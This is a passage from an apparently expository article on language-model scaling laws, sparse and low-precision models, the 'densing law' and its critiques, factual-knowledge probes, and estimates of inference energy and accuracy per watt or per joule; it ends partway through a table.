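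The answer is also sensitive to the constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, the 20-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion training tokens, and its total compute would exceed Chinchilla's. Smaller models would still be better, but the best size would more than double to about 35 billion parameters, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, for a saving of 26%.

Such calculations apply the loss equation at far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues tested. To check whether the equation holds there, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating text. The loss was still falling at the longest training lengths, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Average scores on a broad set of tests also kept improving.

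However, the improvement was slower than standard fits imply. Equations fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more text. No version of the equation fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. A developer who relies on a standard fit may therefore choose a model that is too small.

Developers now train open models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 29 per parameter for the 70-billion version and 290 for the 7-billion version. It trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or about 210 per parameter for the 70-billion version and 1,900 for the 8-billion version.

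Repeated sampling, in which a system makes several attempts at a problem, strengthens the case for small models because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 30% success rate has a 66% chance in three attempts. A model a quarter of the size with a 15% success rate can make 12 attempts with the same compute, which gives it an 86% chance.

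In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) add this effect to the Chinchilla equation:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ, where k = (inference compute per token)/(2N)**

L is now the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt is correct. Since k falls as N rises, the last term raises the predicted loss of large models. Roberts and colleagues set the inference compute to that of one pass through Chinchilla, which allows 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. Both this equation and a separate model of accuracy gave best ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter. To check this, they trained small models at ratios far above Chinchilla's, and these did better than models trained at Chinchilla's ratio.

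The 106 models behind the fits all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, while the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP. The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user gets the full benefit only with a reliable way to pick out the correct attempt, such as running tests on a program. Extra attempts also help less when a model solves some problems nearly always and others almost never.

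### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in most or all of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts, and the rest are unused. The total parameters (N_tot) include every expert, and the computer has to store them all. The active parameters (N_act) are the ones that process a given token, so N_act replaces N in the 6ND and 2N rules.

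DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per total parameter or 400 per active parameter. A rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" is therefore ambiguous for sparse models.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, proposed a loss equation that includes total parameters and sparsity. At Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extended it to cover the size of the experts:

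**L = e + a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N_tot^γ G^η)**

S is the share of parameters that are inactive for each token. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. Sarkar and colleagues fitted the equation to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They held the largest models out of the fit, and the typical error on those models was about 0.008 nats.

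With the fitted constants and G set to 4, raising a model's total parameters from 500 million to 5 billion while keeping 250 million active lowers the predicted loss by 0.14 nats, with no increase in operations per token. Raising the active parameters to 2.5 billion as well lowers it by another 0.08 nats but takes ten times as many operations. Raising the total alone therefore gives nearly two-thirds of the combined improvement.

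Both studies found that, for a fixed number of training operations, loss kept falling across the whole tested range as models became sparser. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training tokens. When Abnar and colleagues capped the total size, however, they found a best level of sparsity, because a small model that is too sparse has too few active parameters for each token.

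Counting only operations overstates the efficiency of sparse models, because it ignores the time spent moving tokens between experts on different chips. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that, on 512 chips, their sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their densest. When they fixed the hardware and time, at 32 chips for five days, instead of the number of operations, the best design was less sparse than the maximum of 98.5%. Its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design's.

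Models with the same loss can differ in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on most tests, but sparser models did worse at reading comprehension. They suggested that reading comprehension depends more on computation per token, but did not establish this.

Repeated text also harms sparse models more than dense ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and sparse models with the same active parameters and the same total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. With 80 million active parameters, about eight passes through the data did little harm to the dense model, while the sparse models began to get worse at four. The sparse models did better than the dense model with fresh text but worse at 32 passes.

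This effect depended mostly on the total number of parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although the sparse models had only 80 million active. This fits the finding of Chai and Xiong that overfitting depends on parameters per distinct token, if N includes the inactive experts. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage. With strong enough dropout, the sparse models beat the dense ones even after 64 passes, but no remedy worked as well as training on fresh text.

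### Numerical precision

The number of bits used to store each parameter also affects loss and cost. Developers commonly use 16 bits. With 4 bits, the parameters take a quarter of the memory and the chip moves less data per token, but rounding makes each parameter less exact.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat a model trained at low precision as if it had fewer parameters. For the stored parameters, the effective number is

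**N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P/γ))**

where P is now the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. N_eff then replaces N in the Chinchilla equation. If γ were 2.5 bits, for example, a model would keep 96% of its effective parameters at 8 bits and 80% at 4 bits. With the published Chinchilla exponent, losing that 20% raises the model penalty by about 8%, or less than 0.01 nats for a model of Chinchilla's size. The values passed between layers and the stored results of attention have similar factors, and these multiply, so reducing everything to 4 bits does more damage.

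Kumar and colleagues fitted their equations to 465 training runs and tested them on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When they optimised model size, data and precision together, the best training precision was about 7 to 8 bits.

Rounding a model after training adds loss that grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with the number of parameters, so the loss is greatest for small models trained on a lot of text. The inference calculation favours such models when use is heavy. A developer who plans to compress a model before serving it may therefore do better with a somewhat larger model and less training text than that calculation alone implies.

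Parameter count alone no longer determines a model's loss or its running cost. A dense model with 20 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, while a sparse model with the same total but only 1 billion parameters active for each token takes a twentieth of that. Each model's loss also depends on how much distinct text it was trained on, how often training repeated that text, and the numerical precision of its stored parameters.

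## How many parameters a fixed level of ability needs over time

A loss equation describes one training recipe, but recipes keep improving, so a later model can often match an earlier one with fewer parameters. Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, appeared in September 2023. About four months later, MiniCPM-2.4B did roughly as well on common tests with a third as many parameters, not counting embeddings. A team at Tsinghua University used such comparisons to estimate how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given score was falling. They posted their study in December 2024 and published a larger version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarises the larger version.

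Their measure, capability density, compares a model with a series of reference models that all follow one recipe:

**density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters**

A model's density is its effective size, meaning the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well, divided by its actual number of parameters. Reference models have a density of 1 by definition, and a 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

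### Converting a test score into a model size

The team calculates effective size from two fitted curves, one linking size to loss and the other linking loss to test score. A single curve from size to score would be hard to fit, because small models score close to chance on difficult tests. Their loss on the correct answers still falls steadily as they grow. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train small reference models of several sizes on different amounts of text, measure their loss on the test's answers, and fit L = a/N^α + b/D^β. This is the Chinchilla equation without its floor.
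2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known losses: S = d + c/(1 + e^(γ(L − l))). Here d is the score from guessing, d + c is the highest possible score, l is the loss halfway up the curve and γ sets its steepness.
3. Invert the second curve to find the loss that corresponds to the new model's score: L = l + (1/γ) ln(c/(S − d) − 1).
4. Invert the first curve, with the training text fixed at a standard amount D₀, to find the effective size: N_eff = [a/(L − b/D₀^β)]^(1/α).

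For the second step, the team used models from its own MiniCPM-3 family, including versions saved partway through training. It fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the curve predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters fairly well.

This example of the inversion uses invented constants. A multiple-choice test has four options, so d = 0.25 and c = 0.75. The other values are γ = 5, l = 0.6 nats, α = 0.2, a data term of 0.1 nats, and a = 0.6 with N in billions. A score of 70% corresponds to a loss of 0.519 nats and an effective size of 6.0 billion parameters, and a score of 75% to 0.461 nats and 12.6 billion. Raising the score by five points more than doubles the effective size because loss falls slowly as size increases.

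### The densing law

The 2024 study tested 29 open base models, which are models not tuned to follow instructions. It used five benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model could match it with less than a tenth of the parameters. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, had densities of about 3.

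The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date:

**ln(maximum density) = gt + constant**

The fitted slope g was about 0.007 per day, so density doubled about every (ln 2)/g = 0.693/0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. At that rate, density would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in the four months between Mistral-7B and MiniCPM-2.4B, whose sizes differ by a factor of 2.9.

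The journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a slightly longer doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall by a factor of about 11 each year. The team calls this trend the densing law and infers falling prices from it.

The trend tracks the best models at each date. Because a record can only stay the same or rise, the method itself partly produces the upward trend. Releasing more models also gives developers more chances to set a record, even if the typical model does not improve. On MMLU alone, where the team extended the analysis back to GPT-3, the doubling time shortened from about 144 days before ChatGPT to 95 days after it. The team attributes this partly to the greater number of good small models, so some of the acceleration may come from more attempts.

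A model can also be very capable without having a high density. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models in the 2024 study but did not have the highest density. The team's explanation is that developers can rarely afford to fully optimise the training of such a large model.

### What the density figures depend on

The choice of reference models affects the doubling time as well as the densities. If every effective size were too large by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. An error in α would change it, because differences in the logarithm of effective size are proportional to 1/α. If the true α were 0.25 instead of 0.20, and nothing else changed, a doubling time of 3.3 months for models of equal size would become about 4.1 months. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, 2026) calls the densing law suspicious partly because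 its developers calibrated it with tiny in-house models, and also objects to uncontrolled confounding factors and the statistical treatment.

The method assumes that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they share a recipe, but this is in tension with the team's description of progress as an increase in α. If a new recipe raised the exponent from α to α′ and changed nothing else, a model of size N would have an effective size of N^(α′/α), so larger models would be denser. A constant density fits better with the 2017 finding by Hestness and colleagues that better designs lowered the loss curve without making it steeper.

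The link from loss to score is another source of error. Changing the training data, the text used to measure loss, the task or the test procedure can change the shape of the relationship, and occasionally its direction. The S-curve also becomes nearly flat near the top score. In the invented example, a score of 90% corresponds to an effective size of about 2.5 trillion parameters, and no reference model of any size could reach 95% with the standard amount of text. Researchers therefore have to replace benchmarks as models approach the top score, which makes densities from different periods harder to compare.

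Test contamination can inflate density because even a few extra points can raise it a lot. The team left out instruction-tuned models partly because their tuning data might resemble the test questions, but acknowledged that many developers now put such data into pretraining. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than base models, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers used reinforcement learning to familiarise the models with the task before testing. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their advantage, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning was real. The experiment does not measure contamination in the density study, but a familiarity effect even a fifth as large could double a model's density.

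Some of the growth in density also comes from using more computation in training. Llama-1 trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and the team credits much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner datasets. Sturgeon and Chan ask whether the law could reflect more computation spent on small models. The corrected Chinchilla constants suggest that the quantity of text explains only a small part of the rise. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion lowers its loss as much as giving it 2.3 times the parameters would. Density rose more than thirtyfold between Llama-1 and the best models of 2024, so most of the rise must have come from better data, better methods or inflated scores.

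Density accounts for a model's parameter count, which is only one part of the cost of an answer. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, both produce models that are cheaper to run. The team compared several such models with their originals, including smaller versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original, perhaps because the others had too little training after compression. A compressed model can still be worthwhile even if it is less dense. If pruning cut a model from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion and its effective size from 16 billion to 6 billion, density would fall from 2 to 1.5, but each token would take half as many operations.

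A small model that generates many reasoning tokens can match a larger one that answers immediately. This would count as an improvement in density even if the small model used more computation. The team suggests that future studies compare effective and actual inference operations instead of parameters.

### Stored facts have not become denser

If progress let developers fit everything a model can do into fewer parameters, a new model should answer more factual questions correctly than an old model of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Portugal to the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of obscure computer scientists. Li removed 89 flawed questions and scored each model by the share of the remaining questions it answered correctly, averaged over seven levels of difficulty.

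The main analysis used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li fitted accuracy to release date and the logarithm of total parameters. In a fit without dates, ten times as many parameters added 14.9 percentage points to accuracy, so doubling the parameters added 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should therefore gain 1.29 points a month, or about 15 points a year.

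After accounting for model size, the measured gain in accuracy was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. At that rate, factual density would double in nearly three years, and even at the top of the interval, doubling would take 13 months. When Li ignored model size, accuracy rose by almost a point a month, but only because newer open models tended to be larger.

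Li ran the same kind of analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | Open models | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Li's factual questions, calibration set | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |

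Progress was fastest on the tests that need the most reasoning. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the result on the much larger set of factual questions.

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters between facts, language and procedures such as reasoning. One procedure can answer many questions, so a better recipe may let a model learn it with fewer parameters. Each arbitrary fact, however, has to be stored separately. If someone knows only that an institution opened between 1500 and 2025, the exact year contains about 9 bits of information. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so storing each such year would take roughly 2.5 to 4.5 parameters, however good the recipe.

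This explanation fits the results, but Li did not measure how models divide their parameters. Even if models have a storage limit, they may not have reached it. A small model may miss an obscure fact because the fact rarely appeared in its training text, and developers have little reason to teach such facts. Li found that models were more likely to know facts about things that people often read about online. The lack of progress could partly reflect developers' choice of training data.

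Another possible explanation is that newer models contain more knowledge but refuse to answer when an answer is uncertain, which Li counts the same as a wrong answer. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because an earlier version of the study still found no gain over time, even though its scoring favoured refusing over answering wrongly. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal.

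Sturgeon and Chan reanalysed that earlier version. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code did not score models as the paper described. Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days, without outside review. The result on progress over time still held when Sturgeon and Chan controlled for the developer and the model family, removed reasoning variants and tried both scoring methods. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every case.

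Li's claim to have falsified the densing law is disputed because the law was not intended to cover the recall of obscure facts. The methods also differ, as the densing law follows the densest base model at each date, while Li's regression follows the average model and includes tuned ones. This difference makes the predicted 1.3 points a month an imperfect benchmark, but it cannot easily explain why the same kind of regression finds rapid progress on GPQA Diamond and almost none on facts.

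The number of parameters needed for a fixed level of ability therefore depends on the ability. A recent small model can replace an older large one on many reasoning tests, but probably not as a store of obscure facts. Longer reasoning helps only a little with facts. Across 30 pairs of models, turning it on raised Li's factual score by an average of 2.3 points, with no benefit on the hardest questions.

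Sparse models can store more facts in extra experts without adding to the operations per token. Among the 41 sparse models in Li's calibration set, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual accuracy and active parameters for 41%. Sturgeon and Chan caution that part of this gap arises because the models' active sizes were so similar, but their other comparisons also favoured total size.

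## Energy per prediction, estimated from published models and chips

Capability density is based on parameter counts, but the electricity a prediction takes depends on how many operations the model performs and on the chip that performs them. Desislavov and colleagues estimated this energy for image and language models published between 2012 and 2021 to see whether it was growing exponentially, as parameter counts were reported to be. They concluded that energy per prediction grew exponentially for models that set accuracy records but stayed almost constant for models in general use.

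Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo revised the 2021 preprint for a journal as *Trends in AI inference energy consumption* (2023), which they presented as going beyond laws that relate performance to parameters. The preprint contrasts its findings with the growth in parameters described by Hestness, Kaplan, Henighan and their colleagues. But slow growth in energy per prediction is compatible with scaling laws, because they have no variable for time.

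### From published figures to joules

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Find the number of operations in one forward pass, which means classifying one image or processing one piece of text.
2. Fit a trend line to the operations per joule of Nvidia chips launched from 2010 to 2021, and read off the value at the model's release date.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

Papers on image models usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so Desislavov and colleagues doubled those counts. For example, *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) lists 0.70 billion operations for EfficientNet-B1, which becomes 1.40 billion. Desislavov and colleagues also used each model's accuracy from a single view of the image. AlexNet's developers had averaged ten predictions from different crops of each image, which takes ten times as many operations.

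The chip figures also needed a correction. Nvidia's V100, from 2018, has special circuits called tensor cores, with a peak rating of 125 trillion operations per second. At the chip's rated power of 300 watts, that is 417 billion operations per joule. Real models cannot use tensor cores for every step, so the researchers used Nvidia's published speed tests. Image models ran on average 2.27 times as fast with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers alone. Multiplying the V100's 32-bit rating of 15.7 trillion operations per second by 2.27 gives 35.7 trillion operations per second, or 119 billion per joule.

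By this measure, efficiency on image models rose about twentyfold between a desktop chip from 2010 and the A100 from 2020. Much of the later improvement came from computing with less precise numbers. At 32 bits, the A100 is rated at 49 billion operations per joule, slightly below the V100's 52 billion.

### Why parameters are a poor guide to operations

AlexNet has 61 million parameters and EfficientNet-B1 has 7.8 million, yet both take about 1.4 billion operations per image. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and reuse the same parameters at every position. A larger picture has more positions, so it takes more operations without adding parameters.

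The preprint prints the relation as a sum, with operations proportional to depth + width² + resolution². Tan and Le give a product:

**operations ∝ depth × width² × resolution²**

The number of operations is proportional to depth × width² × resolution². Depth is the number of layers. At each position in the image, a layer's operations scale with its input channels times its output channels, which gives width². The number of positions gives resolution², so doubling the resolution quadruples the operations.

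The sum appears to be a misprint, because Desislavov and colleagues used the product in their calculations. No published count was available for EfficientNet-L2, the largest model in that family, so they scaled up from EfficientNet-B7, which takes 74 billion operations. EfficientNet-L2 is 1.71 times as deep and 2.15 times as wide, and its images have 1.33 times the resolution. The product gives 74 × 1.71 × 2.15² × 1.33², or about 1,040 billion operations, while the sum would give about 190 billion.

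Across the convolutional networks in the study, the correlation between parameters and operations was 0.77. Parameters and operations are related because designers tend to increase depth, width and resolution together, but there are large exceptions. One version of ResNeXt-101 has 829 million parameters and takes 306 billion operations, while EfficientNet-L2 has 480 million parameters and takes more than three times as many operations.

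For image transformers, the correlation between parameters and operations was 0.99. These models cut the picture into patches, treat each patch as a token and use nearly every parameter once per token, so with a fixed number of patches, operations are almost proportional to parameters. One very large model, ViT-G/14, also raises the correlation. It has five times as many parameters as the next largest transformer in the sample, and without it the correlation is about 0.96. Operations also depend on resolution. DeiT-base, with 86 million parameters, takes 36 billion operations at its standard resolution and 112 billion at a higher one.

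### Record-setting models and models in general use

In 2012, AlexNet correctly classified 56.5% of test images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. EfficientNet-L2, trained with a method called Meta Pseudo Labels, reached 90.2% but used 730 times as many operations per image as AlexNet.

More efficient chips offset part of the increase in operations. AlexNet would use about 0.07 joules per image on a 2012 server chip that the study rates at 20 billion operations per joule. EfficientNet-L2 would use about 8.7 joules on a V100, 125 times as much. ViT-G/14 reached 90.45% accuracy with an estimated 5,270 billion operations per image, five times as many as EfficientNet-L2 for a gain of a quarter of a percentage point. At the A100's adjusted efficiency, that is about 40 joules, which a human body uses in less than half a second.

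Meanwhile, developers were also getting more accuracy from small budgets. EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% in 2019 with almost exactly AlexNet's number of operations. By the study's method, it would use about 0.012 joules on a V100, a sixth of AlexNet's energy. Later models also matched earlier scores with fewer operations, both on ImageNet and on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks:

| Earlier model | Score | Operations, billions | Later model | Score | Operations, billions |
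|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 2014 | 71.6% | 31 | MobileNetV2, 2018 | 72.0% | 0.6 |
| NASNet-A, 2017 | 82.7% | 47.6 | EfficientNet-B4, 2019 | 82.9% | 8.4 |
| AmoebaNet-A, 2018 | 83.9% | 208 | EfficientNetV2-S, 2021 | 83.9% | 17.6 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 75.1 (GLUE) | 30 | MobileBERT tiny, 2020 | 75.8 (GLUE) | 3.1 |
| BERT-Large, 2018 | 82.1 (GLUE) | 79 | ELECTRA-Base, 2020 | 83.5 (GLUE) | 29 |

The reductions range from less than threefold to about fiftyfold. They come from favourable pairs in the study's data, so they show what was possible rather than a typical rate of progress.

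Desislavov and colleagues summarised the image models with two trend lines. Energy per prediction rises exponentially for the most accurate model of each year, even with improvements in chips, but is nearly flat across all the models they collected. They associate the flat line with general use because a record-setting model usually has an efficient successor within a year or two, which industry tends to adopt.

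That argument is plausible, but the flat line does not test it, because the researchers had no data on how often anyone used each model. They chose about 90 image models by citations and accuracy, giving accuracy more weight for recent ones. The result also depends on how many small versions developers published. Sixteen of the entries are eight EfficientNet networks, each listed twice, once with ordinary training and once with a method that used extra images. The line would rise much more steeply if it included only the largest version of each design.

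### Fewer and less comparable language models

The evidence on language is thinner, since only 11 of the study's 19 language models have GLUE scores. Desislavov and colleagues found the same pattern as for images, with a steeper rise among the largest models, but part of that rise comes from longer inputs. GPT-3's 740,000 billion operations are for 2,048 tokens, while the 26 billion for ELMo, a model from 2018, are for 128. GPT-3 therefore uses about 28,000 times as many operations as ELMo per input, but only about 1,800 times as many per token. GPT-3's count is 361 billion operations per token, close to the 350 billion that the 2N rule gives.

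The data end in 2021, before chatbots became widely used. A chatbot needs about one forward pass for every token it writes, whereas a classifier needs only one in total. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median estimate of 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules) per query to a large, well-optimised system, and estimates that long reasoning takes more than ten times as much. Energy per answer could therefore rise even if energy per forward pass stayed flat, and neither measure includes growth in the number of uses.

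### Rated power and metered energy

Desislavov and colleagues' correction for tensor cores made their estimates less optimistic, but it still started from the chip's peak 32-bit speed, which many models never approach. In Nvidia tests reported in their appendix, a V100 using mixed precision classified 6,176 images per second with EfficientNet-B0, which takes 0.78 billion operations per image. That is 4.8 trillion operations per second, while the method assumes 35.7 trillion. At full rated power, each image would take about seven times the estimated energy. A partly idle chip probably draws less, so the true error may be smaller.

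Efficient designs may fall furthest short of a chip's rated performance. Tan and Le found that EfficientNet-B1 ran only 5.7 times as fast as ResNet-152, an older network, although it needed a sixteenth of the operations. If EfficientNet-B1 used a V100 as poorly as EfficientNet-B0 did, it would take nearly 0.09 joules per image, slightly more than the estimate for AlexNet. AlexNet presumably also fell short of its own chip's rating, so this does not show that energy rose, but it makes the sixfold saving much less certain than the equal operation counts.

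If the estimates were too low by the same factor for every model, the slopes of the trend lines would not change. Errors that vary between designs could change the slopes, especially if the errors are larger for recent designs.

Estimates of training energy appear to have the same weakness. *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* reports that estimates for image models can be substantially wrong whether they use operation counts or rated chip power. In *WattLayer*, Sardi, Alberi Morel and colleagues (2026) propose estimating energy layer by layer, and note that the field still lacks a standard method for inference.

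### Does energy grow double-exponentially?

In December 2024, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, published an analysis of the energy that 1,200 ImageNet models use for inference. Its title appears to contradict the finding of nearly flat energy. In ordinary exponential growth, each extra percentage point of accuracy would multiply energy by the same factor. In double-exponential growth, the factor itself keeps growing, as in

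**energy = exp(a × exp(b × accuracy))**

where a and b are positive constants. The horizontal axis is accuracy, whereas Desislavov and colleagues' trend lines run over time.

Their data in fact show the same acceleration. The EfficientNet models share a basic design and came out together, so comparing them removes most of the effect of progress over time:

| Step | Accuracy | Operations multiply by | Factor per percentage point |
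|---|---|---|---|
| B0 to B2 | 77.1% to 80.1% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B2 to B4 | 80.1% to 82.9% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| B4 to B6 | 82.9% to 84.0% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| B6 to B7 | 84.0% to 84.3% | 1.9 | about 9 |

A power law can also produce growth this steep. If the error rate falls towards a floor as a power law, operations rise faster than exponentially as accuracy nears its ceiling, and over a few percentage points of accuracy the curve can look double-exponential. The conference version of the study, *The Hidden Joules* (Yang and Armour, 2025), dropped "double-exponential" from the title. Its abstract describes a steep decline in accuracy gains as energy rises, which is a safer description.

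Better training can also shift the whole curve. In November 2019, less than six months after the EfficientNet models appeared, researchers retrained the same networks with 300 million extra images, using a method called Noisy Student. The retrained B3 reached 84.1% accuracy with 3.6 billion operations, while the original B6 had needed 38 billion to reach 84.0%. Raising accuracy along either curve still took many more operations, but the number needed for a fixed accuracy had fallen by about a factor of ten.

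Studies still disagree about typical models. *The Hidden Joules* states in its plain-language summary that newer models tend to use much more energy for slightly better accuracy, while the 2021 study by Desislavov and colleagues found almost no rise in energy across all its models. The choice of chips may explain part of the difference, because the 2021 study paired each model with chips of its own time. The adjusted efficiency of server chips rose about sixfold between 2012 and 2018. If energy per image stayed flat over that period, operations per image must also have risen about sixfold, and measuring every model on a single chip would show that as an increase in energy.

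The samples also differ, and neither is weighted by use. In both studies, the last few points of accuracy take a lot of energy. The claim that energy stayed flat for the models people used has weaker support, because it rests on rated chip speeds and on a sample that may not represent those models.

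## Measured accuracy per joule

Desislavov and colleagues estimated energy from chips' rated speed and power, but real models often run well below those ratings. A more direct method is to measure a chip's power while a model running on it answers questions, then score the answers. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intelligence per Watt* with more than 20 language models and about a million questions. They reported that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 and accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Their measurements are good evidence of rapid progress, but their split of the gains between better models and better hardware is misleading.

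### Reading a chip's power

Most modern chips have sensors that measure the chip's power draw. Saad-Falcon and colleagues read these every 50 milliseconds, using software from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Multiplying each reading by the time until the next one and adding up the products gives the energy in joules. They ran each question ten times and averaged the results. They put the error of such software readings at 10–15%.

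Readings also depend on test conditions. A hot chip uses more energy than a cool one for the same computation, so the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) warns that the length of a test and the pause before the next one affect the result. Readings from different manufacturers may also measure different things, and NVIDIA's *gpu telemetry with ai perf* advises against comparing Nvidia and AMD readings without checking this first.

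The study counts only the energy used by the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. On Apple computers, it counts only the graphics part of the chip. It leaves out the host computer's processor, cooling, and the electricity a machine uses while idle. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, put accelerators at 50–70% of a data centre's energy use, so the whole facility uses about 1.4 to 2 times as much energy as its accelerators. Idle energy use could matter more for a personal computer, which is idle most of the day.

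### Four ratios

The study covers "local" models, which have at most 20 billion active parameters and can run on a powerful personal computer. It runs them on accelerators ranging from the M4 Max in a desktop Mac to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Half a million of its questions are real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection, and another half a million are reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning. The rest are 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines.

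Saad-Falcon and colleagues define four measures of efficiency:

- **accuracy per watt** = average accuracy ÷ average power
- **accuracy per joule** = average accuracy ÷ average energy per answer
- **perplexity per watt** = 1 ÷ (average perplexity × average power)
- **perplexity per joule** = 1 ÷ (average perplexity × average energy per answer)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity is better, and a ratio that divides by perplexity is better when it is higher. In the paper's title, "intelligence per watt" means accuracy per watt.

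Accuracy per joule reflects the electricity used to produce an answer, while accuracy per watt ignores how long the answer takes. Suppose two systems both answer 60% of questions correctly. One draws 50 watts for 40 seconds, or 2,000 joules per answer, and the other draws 200 watts for 4 seconds, or 800 joules. The slower system has four times the accuracy per watt, but the faster one has 2.5 times the accuracy per joule.

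Accuracy per watt is easily confused with performance per watt, a standard measure of computers. Performance per watt is the same as operations per joule because performance is measured in operations per second. Chung and colleagues make the same point about tokens per second per watt. Accuracy is not a speed, so accuracy per watt does not measure energy use. It is useful when power itself is limited, as in a phone that must not overheat.

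Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule often rank models differently in the study's own results, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues state that rankings stay the same across all four measures. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives the average power, which was about 253 watts on the B200 for every Qwen3 model from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy per watt therefore ranks these models by accuracy alone. The 32-billion-parameter model has 21% higher accuracy per watt than the 8-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model has 47% higher accuracy per joule.

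Hardware rankings can also reverse when accuracy is measured per joule instead of per watt. On 80 command-line tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 37.5% on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 39.7% on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Mac achieved 3.7 times the accuracy per watt, but the H100s achieved 3.0 times the accuracy per joule because they finished in about a tenth of the time.

### The gains since 2023

For each year, the researchers paired a leading local model with a leading local accelerator. The last column below is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

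| Year | Model | Accelerator | Questions answered | Percentage points per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 | 271 W |
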